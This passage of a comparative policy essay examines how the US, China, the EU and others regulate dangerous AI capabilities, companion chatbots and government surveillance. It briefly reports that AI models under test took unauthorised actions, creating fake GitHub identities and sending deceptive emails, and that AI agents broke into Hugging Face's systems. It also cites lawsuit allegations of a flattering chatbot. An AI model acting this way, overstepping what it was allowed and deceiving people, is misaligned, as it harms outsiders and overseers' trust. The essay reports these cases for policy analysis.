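| US order of June 2026 | Cyberattacks | Give the government up to 30 days' early access | No |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, among many others | Leave sensitive weapons data out of training | No |
| EU AI Act | "Systemic risks", which under the code of practice include weapons and cyberattacks | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, prevent theft | Yes |
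| G42's framework | Biological threats and cyberattacks | Test models and add safeguards as they become more capable | No, it is the company's own policy |

President Trump signed the American order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models perform in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and protects secret American ones, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early.

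Trump's AI order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to other trusted partners, so officials would see the model before the chosen banks or utilities do, and the public might wait longer still. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* instead describes the 30 days as falling before public release. The order sets deadlines for agencies but imposes no duties on developers, and it states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance.

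The benchmark covers only cyberattacks, although governments supposedly agree most about the danger of biological weapons. Tests by CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, whose remit includes biological and chemical weapons, partly fill this gap. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that in May CAISI signed agreements, also voluntary, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models for national security risks before release.

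China's approach starts earlier, with the training data. Sheehan and Singer quote Framework 2.0 as telling developers to "ensure exclusion" of sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. If a model never learned how to make a nerve agent, an attacker cannot extract that knowledge from it, even after the developer publishes the model, as many Chinese companies do. But the framework warns that terrorists could obtain such knowledge through retrieval, in which a model looks up documents while it answers, and filtering the training data does not prevent that. Filtering is even less useful against cyberattacks, because the same code that teaches a model to program well also teaches it to find flaws in software.

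Geopolitechs notes that version 1.0 already mentioned malicious actors gaining access to nuclear or biochemical weapons. Among China's binding rules, the closest to addressing this risk is the Interim Measures' ban on content that promotes terrorism, which covers what a chatbot says to the public, regardless of the model's capabilities.

Only the EU puts a legal duty on developers. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and to protect the models and the computers that hold them. The code of practice for these models lists cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks that signatories must always examine. Developers do the testing themselves, and the Act doesn't require them to wait for official approval.

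If binding duties are the best evidence of a government's goals, the EU is the most serious of the four about misuse. But the duty places relatively little burden on Europe, since most of the companies it covers are American or Chinese. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it is not designed to keep dangerous capabilities from governments.

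G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, published its framework in February 2025. It sets four levels of safeguards for releasing a model and four for protecting it from theft, and requires higher levels as a model approaches dangerous capabilities. If G42 can't reach the required level for release, it must restrict what the model can do. G42 presumes a model is below the danger threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that testers have already judged to be clearly below that threshold.

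G42's policy is better evidence of its government's goals than most companies' policies are, because the group's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. G42 also depends on American chips, which the US government allows to be exported on condition that buyers keep them secure. The policy's rules against theft may therefore be meant to reassure American suppliers as well as to stop terrorists.

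### How testers look for dangerous capabilities

All four texts except China's data rule rely on testing before release. For cyberattacks, testers typically give a model tasks an attacker would need to complete, such as finding a flaw in a program, writing code to exploit it and moving through a copy of a company's network. For biology, they may ask it to explain why an experiment failed, or compare novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet. Testers often switch off the model's safeguards first, because an attacker might find a way around them.

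Tests of a model's cyber skills can themselves be dangerous. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and turned off key safeguards.

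Test results are useful only if someone acts on them. In the EU, a provider that finds an unacceptable risk has a legal duty to reduce it. The American order does not specify what happens if a model scores high enough on the NSA's benchmark to cause concern.

### Whether the American scheme is voluntary

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says this ended public access to both. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July.

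The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, concludes that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. Its political opponents partly agree. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, calling the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". OpenAI's statement is the best evidence, since the company had no reason to invent a request that delayed its product.

Just Security points out that the administration could not have created a licence without a statute, and that the order relies on none. The Commerce Department had to use export law to restrict Anthropic's models. A company that refuses a request under the order breaks no rule, though it may reasonably fear action by another department. Anthropic has since made newer versions of Fable generally available, so the June restriction did not become a lasting ban.

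The choice of export controls is also evidence of the goal, because they exist to keep technology from foreigners and do not usually target American criminals. The Next Web describes the June decision as cutting off foreign access entirely. Allies also have to ask for access. PPC Land reports that the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic to use Mythos the day before Trump signed the order.

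Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the order's threshold for covered models is classified, while its framework for cooperation is merely unpublished. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) says the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because a published test would show attackers which skills matter and let developers train for it. That reason doesn't apply to the list of trusted partners or the procedure for choosing them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, treats September's Joint Commitment, which covers independent audits and internal controls, as a continuation of self-regulation.

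### Training compute as a threshold

The EU, California and South Korea decide which models need special scrutiny partly by training compute. For a typical language model, engineers estimate the number of operations as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training software corrects the model's errors.

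Lawmakers have practical reasons to use compute as a threshold. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an inspector can check it against chip use and electricity bills. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and a small firm can't cross the threshold by accident.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 21 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4×10¹¹) × (2.1×10¹³), or about 5×10²⁵, operations.

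The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training this model took five times that many. If the developer offers it in the EU, wherever the company is based, it must notify the Commission and meet the Act's duties on testing, incidents and security. The developer may argue that the model is not dangerous despite its size, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

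California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The example model was trained with half that many, so the law does not cover it, even if its developer is rich enough to count as a large developer. SB 53 also counts later training, so the same model would become a frontier model if the developer used more than another 5×10²⁵ operations to train it further.

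South Korea's AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties on high-performance systems only above a compute level of 10²⁶, which is set by decree. GCSP notes that the Korean rules also include criteria for a system's capability and its effect on society. The example is below the compute level, so these duties do not apply to it, although the Act's transparency rules may.

A company could therefore have to test whether this model can help people make biological weapons to be allowed to sell it in Paris, but the Californian and Korean laws would not require the test. A threshold also reflects how many companies a government is willing to burden and how many it can supervise, so this difference does not by itself show that Europeans fear biological weapons more.

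### What a compute threshold misses

*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* discusses compute thresholds as a proxy, something regulators measure in place of what they care about. A proxy can be misspecified, so that it no longer tracks the purpose of the rule, and compute fails to track that purpose in several ways.

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to produce a given ability. If the compute needed fell to a third of its previous level each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1×10²⁵ after two years and 3.7×10²⁴ after three. After three years, a model as dangerous as the ones the lawmakers had in mind would fall below even the EU's threshold.

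Specialised models can be dangerous at a much smaller size. A model trained on genetic sequences may contain a great deal of information about viruses without covering subjects such as history or law. President Biden's 2023 order, since rescinded, therefore set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data, a thousandth of its general threshold. SB 53 has no separate threshold for biological models.

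A developer can also gain another model's abilities through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to the Associated Press (2026). The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Beijing rejected the accusation. A model trained this way benefits from computing that another developer paid for, and that computing does not count towards the model's own total.

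Training compute also leaves out the computing that people use after training. Someone who runs a thousand copies of a model for a week may find software flaws that one copy would miss in an hour.

The EU can close some of these gaps, because the Commission may designate a smaller model as having systemic risk if its capabilities justify it. The American order uses a direct measure of cyber skill instead of the proxy. As a result, a developer can't be sure whether its model is covered until it has trained and tested it, and outsiders can't check the decision.

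### Open weights

A developer that keeps its weights closed runs the model on its own or a partner's servers, where it can refuse requests, ban users and fix faults. If a developer releases open weights, anyone can download them, run the model privately, change it, and train it further until it stops refusing requests, and the developer can't recall the copies.

American and Chinese officials each tend to see more danger in the kind of model the other country is known for. Chen named two closed American models, Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. Nolan writes that Washington worries most about the open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which keep coming close to the best American ones.

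Each government's view makes sense given its position. Chinese defenders can't use Mythos to find the weak points in their own power grid, but an American agency with access could use it to look for them. TC260 makes this complaint more generally in Framework 3.0, which says that uneven AI development is upsetting the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace. A commentary in China-US Focus puts it more strongly, describing Mythos as cementing technological hegemony and containment.

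Chinese developers argue that open models let security teams inspect and adapt their own tools. At least one incident supports their argument. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face used Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 to investigate. The Straits Times reports that more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Investigators have to study attack code, and a model trained to refuse help with attacks may not distinguish them from attackers.

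The US government can ask OpenAI to delay a launch, but it has no such influence over an open Chinese model that people have already copied around the world. American officials also have China in mind as an attacker. In *Joseph Lin Testimony*, Lin (2026) told a congressional commission that, according to the US government's 2026 threat assessment, China can prepare or carry out disruptive cyberattacks on American infrastructure and would probably disrupt transport if the United States intervened in a conflict over Taiwan.

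Neither government simply opposes the other's kind of model. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to publish open models. TC260 acknowledges in Framework 3.0 that users may remove or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms and that nobody can repair every copy. Sheehan and Singer call the previous version China's first authoritative discussion of these risks. That version warned that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", but proposed little more than better assessment of how flaws spread. The interviewer in an interview published by 华侨网 says version 3.0 goes further and sets out what people may not do when downloading and using open models.

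Open release helps Chinese companies win users abroad despite their shortage of advanced chips, but it also gives any capable attacker, including one who wants to attack China, a free copy of the model. China may soon find it harder to weigh these benefits against the risks. Policy analysts expect that Beijing may tighten its rules as GLM-5.2 and similar models approach the frontier, according to *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026).

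The American framework appears to leave out open-weight models, according to Nolan's sources. The June order makes no such exception, since it defines covered models by their cyber capabilities. The exception would be odd if the only aim were to keep dangerous capabilities from attackers, because a final check before release matters most for a model that nobody can withdraw. It makes more sense if officials also want to decide who gets the strongest models first, which is possible only with closed models. The exception could also have more ordinary explanations, such as that American open models have trailed closed ones and that Chinese developers would not volunteer anyway.

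The EU distinguishes less between open and closed models. The AI Act exempts developers of open models from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. Above the systemic-risk threshold, the developer of a Chinese open model has the same duties to test for misuse as the developer of an American closed one.

American security specialists disagree about how much restriction helps. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports a concern that limiting access to the best American models leaves defenders less able to anticipate what Chinese models will soon be able to do. It also notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without Mythos. If so, withholding the model gives defenders less time than officials hope and deprives them of a useful tool.

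### One goal or two

China and the United States share the goal of keeping biological and chemical weapons from terrorists. A pathogen would not stop at the border of the country whose model helped make it, so each government has reason to want the other country's models to refuse such help, and neither gains if the other fails. Their tools differ, but filtering the training data and testing the finished model could protect the same people, and a country could do both.

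Cyberattacks are different because governments carry them out. The White House's fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists American leadership in AI as an aim alongside cybersecurity and the protection of infrastructure. The order gives the decision on covered models to an agency whose job includes breaking into foreign networks. Chen's essay identifies the rival's models as the threat, while Lin's testimony identifies the rival's hackers. Each government wants to keep these capabilities from attackers, and it counts the other government, but not itself, among them.

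These two national-security goals involve the same tool. If a test shows that a model can shut down a water plant, the model's home government learns what to protect, what to withhold and what it could use. The Strategic Foresight Group counts cyber escalation among the agreed extreme risks, and it is right that the American and Chinese governments both fear it. That shared fear is enough for limited cooperation against criminals who threaten both countries, including the proposed channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. But a protocol aimed at terrorists and rogue actors, like the one Bessent described, would leave American and Chinese agencies free to use the same models against each other.

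## Companion chatbots and the protection of children

Companion chatbots play a friend, partner or relative and keep up the relationship over many conversations. In the twelve months from April 2025, authorities in Italy, New York, California and China all acted against the harm these products can do, especially to children. This comes close to a natural experiment, since the same product caused the same alarm under very different political systems. Rivalry between the United States and China should affect these rules much less than rules on AI models that can break into computer networks, because agencies in both countries have uses for such models, while neither government has a use for a chatbot that encourages a teenager to commit suicide.

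The comparison is imperfect because lawmakers followed the same news. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversation with a character on the platform Character.AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that attention to the case contributed to China's AI safety framework. Two Chinese legal scholars, Dong and Wang (2026), draw on foreign experience to suggest improvements to China's rules. Similar laws would therefore show that governments share a concern, but not that each arrived at it independently.

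### The harm as regulators describe it

Emotional dependence is the concern most specific to companion chatbots. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* describes a dependency that could distort users' relationships with real people. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), New York lawmaker Alex Bores similarly says that people know they are talking to software but start to treat it as human, and that a regular reminder interrupts the growing attachment.

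Regulators also fear that chatbots will use this trust to manipulate people. The California Legislature's analysis *SB 243* (2025) identifies emotional manipulation, particularly when users talk about suicide, as the risk behind the state's first companion chatbot law. China's rules prohibit psychological manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions, and they treat excessive flattery as a cause of dependence.

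The Chinese, Californian and New York laws all address self-harm. Italy's complaints included sexual content reaching minors, which California's law also covers. New York's companion law doesn't mention it, and China prohibits pornographic output for users of all ages.

### Four responses

Italy acted first, without a law specific to companion chatbots. In February 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the American company Luka to stop processing Italian users' data in its companion app, Replika. The app asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender but did not check their age or block users who said they were children. The Garante also objected to sexual replies and to the risks for emotionally fragile people.

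The order relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The Garante reasoned that Luka could not base its use of children's data on a contract because children cannot validly make such a contract. In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million and found that the age checks Luka had since added were still inadequate. The Garante argued from data law because its powers are limited to data, but a child protection agency could have described the danger in the same way.

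New York and California wrote new statutes. The State of New York's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), part of a budget law, took effect in November 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), usually called SB 243, took effect in January 2026.

China's CAC and four other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), here called the companion Measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026.

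| | China's companion Measures | California's SB 243 | New York's law | Italy's Replika decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A simulated human personality and sustained emotional interaction | Humanlike replies and the ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and sustaining personal dialogue | Use of personal data from people in Italy |
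| Reminders and time limits | Reminder every two hours of continuous use; optional time limits for minors | Reminder every three hours for known minors | Reminder at the start and every three hours, for everyone | None |
| Crisis response | Calm the user; in extreme cases, intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Refer the user to a crisis service | Detect the risk and refer the user to a crisis service | None |
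| Age checks | Required | None | None | Required |
| Parental powers | Consent for under-14s, risk alerts, usage summaries, blocking of characters, spending limits | None | None | None |
| Penalties | Suspension and fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation | Up to $15,000 a day | €5 million fine |
| Who may sue | No new right to sue | Anyone injured by a violation | The attorney general | Users, under the GDPR |

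What triggers each law matters because children also confide in chatbots that are not sold as companions. Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16 in 2025, had been talking to ChatGPT, a general assistant. California's SB 243 exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, so the law probably covers a general assistant that also keeps people company. New York exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for research, technical assistance or efficiency, so the maker of a general assistant has a better argument for exemption there.

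China exempts work and study assistants if they involve no sustained emotional interaction. The draft had no list of exemptions, and the Carnegie Endowment said then that the burden would depend on whether the rules covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final list narrows the rules, but some assistants are still hard to classify because a student may ask the same one for help with algebra and then for comfort. Dong and Wang still count the definitions among the Measures' weaknesses.

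### What China changed after the draft

The CAC's draft of the companion Measures, published on 27 December 2025, allowed companies to offer minors emotional companionship with a guardian's consent. The final text prohibits virtual partners and relatives for all minors, even if their parents consent, and requires parental consent for under-14s to use other companions. It also adds fines, whereas the CAC had removed the fines from its 2023 draft on generative AI.

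The government relaxed the rules in other respects. The draft required a person to take over the conversation if a user explicitly spoke of carrying out suicide. The final text drops this requirement, probably because companies would have needed trained staff available day and night. It also drops a ban on imitating the relatives of older users, and it encourages companies to develop companions for the elderly and services for childcare. The government evidently wants the industry to grow without offering romantic companions to teenagers.

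### A 15-year-old tells a chatbot about suicide

Suppose a 15-year-old girl in Shanghai tells a companion chatbot that she has been thinking about suicide.

When a 15-year-old girl registers for a companion chatbot, the provider must ask for information such as her age and a guardian or emergency contact. It should put her in a minors' mode, and it may not give her a character that plays her boyfriend or mother. At her age, she doesn't need parental consent for other kinds of companion.

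If the provider finds that a user is having extreme mood swings, the chatbot must try to calm her and encourage her to seek help. If she clearly shows that her life is in danger, for example because she is about to harm herself, the provider must step in to help and promptly contact her guardian or emergency contact. The companion Measures don't specify what should happen if she has suicidal thoughts but gives no sign of acting on them, so the provider has to judge how serious the danger is.

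In Los Angeles, SB 243 requires the platform to respond earlier but do less. If the girl merely expresses suicidal thoughts, the platform's protocol must refer her to a crisis service, such as a hotline. This duty covers users of all ages, so it applies even if the platform doesn't know that she is 15. If it does know, it must also remind her at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that she should take a break. SB 243 doesn't require anyone to tell her parents.

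California has since passed a stricter law, SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. The law will limit minors' time with chatbots and require operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). They must also assess a chatbot's risks before releasing it (ABC News, 2026, *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids*).

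China's companion Measures already contain a version of each of these duties, so the Californian and Chinese rules have converged since SB 243 became law in October 2025. There is no sign that California copied China. In a California Senate statement, the law's three legislative sponsors attribute it to years of advocacy by lawmakers, families and safety experts.

Parental alerts are probably the most debatable of these duties. A parent who learns of the danger may be able to save the child. But a teenager who expects the chatbot to tell her parents may stop confiding in it and tell no one else. In some families, a parent is also the cause of the distress. China's rule partly addresses this by letting the provider call an emergency contact instead of a parent.

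Age checks also reduce adults' privacy, because a company can't find the minors among its users without learning something about the adults. In the Replika case, a privacy regulator was in effect telling a company to find out more about its users. California's option of treating everyone as a minor avoids this, but adults would then have to accept time limits written for children.

### What the governments share

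The shared goal is to stop chatbots from helping children harm themselves. Binding rules in China, California and New York require providers to respond when users are in danger and to remind users that the chatbot is not a person. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has also required providers to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI.

China's and California's rules on romantic chatbots have also become more similar. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots foreseeably capable of specified harms. According to DLA Piper (2025), he feared it might in effect ban children from using chatbots. Adam's Law instead makes companies liable if they fail to prevent certain harmful output, including romantic role-play and emotional manipulation. China prohibits companies from offering minors romantic relationships with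 chatbots, but lets minors use other chatbots.

The governments differ more over adults. SB 243's sponsors worried about emotional manipulation, but apart from disclosure and reminders, the law's duties concern suicide and sexual content. The Chinese rules prohibit chatbots from making users of any age so dependent that their real relationships suffer, and prohibit companies from designing a service to replace human contact. If a user seems to be growing dependent, the provider must display a reminder that the replies come from AI.

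Dependence on companion chatbots is a problem among adults too. When Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika in February 2023, some adult users spoke of grief. China's companion Measures require providers to warn users, where possible, before closing a service, which would give attached users some time to prepare. Dong and Wang argue that the Measures still identify vulnerable people too crudely and should consider their mental condition. The Garante had a similar concern for emotionally fragile people.

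China's concern for adults could come from paternalism, worry about loneliness or a wish to preserve families, and the text is consistent with all three. Political control is a weaker explanation, because a user who prefers a chatbot's company to her friends' does not obviously threaten the Party.

### National security and private lawsuits

The companion Measures also have political content. They list national security among their purposes, and a risk to it is one of the grounds for requiring a safety assessment. They prohibit output that incites subversion, promotes "historical nihilism" (the Party's term for accounts that reject its version of history) or violates the core socialist values. Training data must also fit those values. The list of political prohibitions is longer in the final version than in the draft. The police ministry is one of the five agencies behind the rules.

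Much of this language is standard in Chinese internet regulation and would probably appear in a rule on any chatbot. The 2023 rules on generative AI already prohibited nearly all of the same content. The language shows that the government won't exempt companion chatbots from political control, but it doesn't show that the government wrote special rules for them for that reason.

The parts written specifically for companions suggest a different goal. A provider must assess its service before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers users' ages, how long they use the service, and how the provider recognises and handles users in extreme states, protects minors and the elderly, and deals with complaints. A regulator mainly worried about dissent would have less use for most of this information. The rules' highest fines, from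 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, apply when a violation harms someone's life or health, though political offences can bring heavier penalties under other laws.

The size of China's fine is still a reason for some doubt, because two days of violations in New York could cost a company more than the Chinese maximum. However, Chinese officials can also suspend a service, which is a stronger measure than a fine. App stores must also act against an app that breaks the rules, for example by displaying a warning, refusing to list it or removing it.

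California relies much more on its citizens to enforce its rules. Under SB 243, an injured person can seek a court order, legal costs and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. This suggests that lawmakers wanted to compensate users as well as correct companies' behavior, and did not want a child's protection to depend on an official's priorities.

Who may sue depends heavily on a country's legal tradition and on what lobbyists will accept, so it is better evidence of whom lawmakers trust to enforce a rule than of what the rule is for. New York's law has much the same purpose as California's, but only the attorney general can enforce it. The GDPR gives Europeans a right to compensation, and China's Civil Code lets injured people sue for damages, even though the companion Measures give them no new right. Chinese prosecutors can also bring public-interest cases on behalf of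 minors.

### Suing OpenAI under older laws

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They sued under consumer protection laws, which prohibit companies from deceiving customers, so they did not have to wait for a chatbot statute or prove that ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot.

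The states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not. Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026) reports Iowa's claims that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or commit suicide. Arizona says ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with their parents. The states also allege that ChatGPT was designed to be agreeable in order to win users' trust, a concern similar to the one behind the Chinese rule against excessive flattery. No court has ruled on these allegations.

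OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry and "not just one company". OpenAI's support for Adam's Law is consistent with this, though a company facing dozens of private suits has an obvious interest in rules that its competitors must also follow.

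All of the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, but Democratic California has passed two chatbot laws for children in two years. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws told officials not to propose overriding state protections for children. Few other reasons for regulating AI have this much support from both parties in the United States.

The attorneys general want more than child protection. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they seek penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, and that some of their demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. A state judge who granted such an order would have to decide whose values count and what would prove that a model is aligned with them.

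## Governments' own use of AI

The attorneys general who sued OpenAI were trying to protect the public from a company. Governments also use AI, and some of their uses, such as searching crowds for wanted faces or selecting military targets, could harm people more than a chatbot can. If a government regulates AI to protect people, we would expect it to restrict its own police too and, to some extent, its army and intelligence services. A government that mainly wants power over the technology would restrict only companies.

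### The EU's ban on social scoring

*Article 5* of the EU's AI Act prohibits a short list of practices. The Commission originally proposed four bans, on manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, some social scoring and some live biometric identification by police. According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the final Act contains more bans, and EU data protection bodies and campaign groups such as Access Now played an important part in defending fundamental rights during the negotiations. The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

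The Act defines social scoring as rating people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It is illegal if the score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. A city could not use AI to rate residents' manners online and move those with low scores down the housing list. A bank may still use repayment records to judge a loan application, because the data and the decision belong to the same setting. The Commission had proposed this ban only for public authorities, but the final version also covers companies.

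Commentators often describe the EU's ban on social scoring as a rejection of China's social credit system, but lawmakers also had reason to worry about European governments. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined data from many agencies to predict which residents might commit welfare fraud, and officials used it in poor neighbourhoods. A court in The Hague stopped it in February 2020 because it violated the right to private life.

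### The EU's limits on live facial recognition

The ban on live biometric identification applies to police who compare the faces of passers-by with a database in real time. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) lists three exceptions: targeted searches for victims and missing people, defence against a specific danger, and tracking down offenders. Police may look for a suspect this way only if the offence is listed in the Act and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

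A member state that wants to use these exceptions must first pass a law allowing it. Police then need approval for each use from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they may start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, and stop and delete the data if they are refused. They may search only for specific people, and a match may not be the only basis for a decision that harms someone.

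The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage. The Act treats these searches as high-risk and requires police to seek approval within 48 hours, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027. Until then, the restrictions come mainly from data protection law and national law.

In March 2025, six weeks after the Act's ban on live facial recognition took effect, Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at prohibited events, which included Budapest Pride. Attending one is a petty offence, so live identification would clearly violate the Act. Police who compared photographs days later could argue that the ban did not apply, although the Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays to prevent evasion.

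*Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the police bans, unlike the others, rest on the EU's power over data protection rather than its power over the internal market. Denmark has an opt-out from EU justice policy, so the ban on live identification by police does not bind it.

### The exemption for armies and intelligence services

The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption covers private contractors as well as public agencies, and it has applied since the day the Act's bans took effect. Chun and colleagues report that negotiators made clear in December 2023 that the Act would not affect member states' security powers or any military use.

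The AI Act's exemption for national security is only limited evidence of the EU's goals, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The EU could not have written rules for French or Polish intelligence agencies even if the European Parliament had wanted them.

The EU AI Act exempts only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so if an intelligence service lends a face-scanning system to the police for an ordinary criminal case, the Act applies to that use. A government could still call a protest movement a threat to national security, but it might have to defend that label in court. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a government can't escape EU law merely by citing national security when it makes telephone companies keep or hand over customers' data.

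### China's social credit system

China's social credit system is a loose collection of blacklists, company records and local schemes that grew out of a 2014 government plan. Many people outside China believe that it gives every citizen a national score that rises and falls with their behaviour and determines what they may do, but no such score exists. The government didn't publish a draft of a general law on social credit until 2022.

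Most of the system deals with businesses. Each company has an 18-character code under which agencies record its licences, inspections and penalties. The part that affects individuals most is the Supreme People's Court's list of people who have not obeyed a court judgment, usually to pay a debt, even though they could. They cannot buy plane tickets or most seats on fast trains, or send their children to expensive private schools. By mid-2019 the authorities had blocked about 27 million attempts to buy air tickets.

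The stories about scores come partly from local experiments. The city of Rongcheng started residents at 1,000 points and added or deducted points for their conduct. In 2019 the national planning agency said that cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them. The State Council, China's cabinet, said in 2020 that agencies need a legal basis to record or punish misconduct. Since 2021, national lists have set out which records and punishments are allowed. Sesame Credit, which is often mistaken for the official score, is a private company's customer rating.

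Little of this needs AI, so the EU's ban would not cover most of it. Stopping a debtor from flying resembles what the EU prohibits, because the punishment has nothing to do with the debt. But some American states also impose an unrelated punishment when they suspend driving licences for unpaid child support.

The system is more dangerous to critics of the government than these comparisons suggest, because it adds to the effect of any unfair judgment. The journalist Liu Hu, who had accused officials of corruption, lost a defamation case and found in 2017 that he could no longer buy a plane ticket. The ban required only a court ruling and a shared database, not a low score.

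### Facial recognition in China

The CAC and the police ministry jointly issued China's rules on facial recognition, which took effect on 1 June 2025 and are fairly strict on companies. A company may process people's faces only for a specific purpose and when it is really necessary. Where it relies on consent, people must give that consent separately and be able to withdraw it. It may not make a face scan the only way to prove identity if another method would do. Nobody may install facial recognition equipment in hotel rooms, public toilets or changing rooms. An organisation that stores the faces of at least 100,000 people must register with the authorities.

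These rules are a response to public complaints. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law lecturer, sued a Hangzhou wildlife park that had begun requiring face scans from season-ticket holders, and the courts ordered the park to delete his data.

The rules restrict the police much less. Equipment in public places must be necessary for public security and have a visible sign. A shop might struggle to meet that test, but public security is the police's job. The rules do not limit police use to a list of serious crimes or require a judge's approval, and Chinese privacy law lets state agencies process personal data without consent to carry out their legal duties. Under a separate State Council regulation on public cameras, in force since April 2025, agencies must follow legal procedures when they consult footage and take no more than their duties require, but they decide for themselves how much that is.

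China's 2023 draft rules would have prohibited the use of facial recognition to analyse a person's race, ethnicity or religion, except for purposes such as national and public security. The final version has no such ban. The ban might not have changed much in Xinjiang because of its security exception. Human Rights Watch documented in 2019 how police there used a data platform to flag people for investigation, most of them from Muslim minorities. Dropping the ban still suggests that the government did not want even a qualified rule against ethnic profiling. The EU prohibits the use of biometric data to infer race, religion or political opinions, with a narrow exception for police who sort images they have lawfully obtained.

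### The Pentagon and Anthropic

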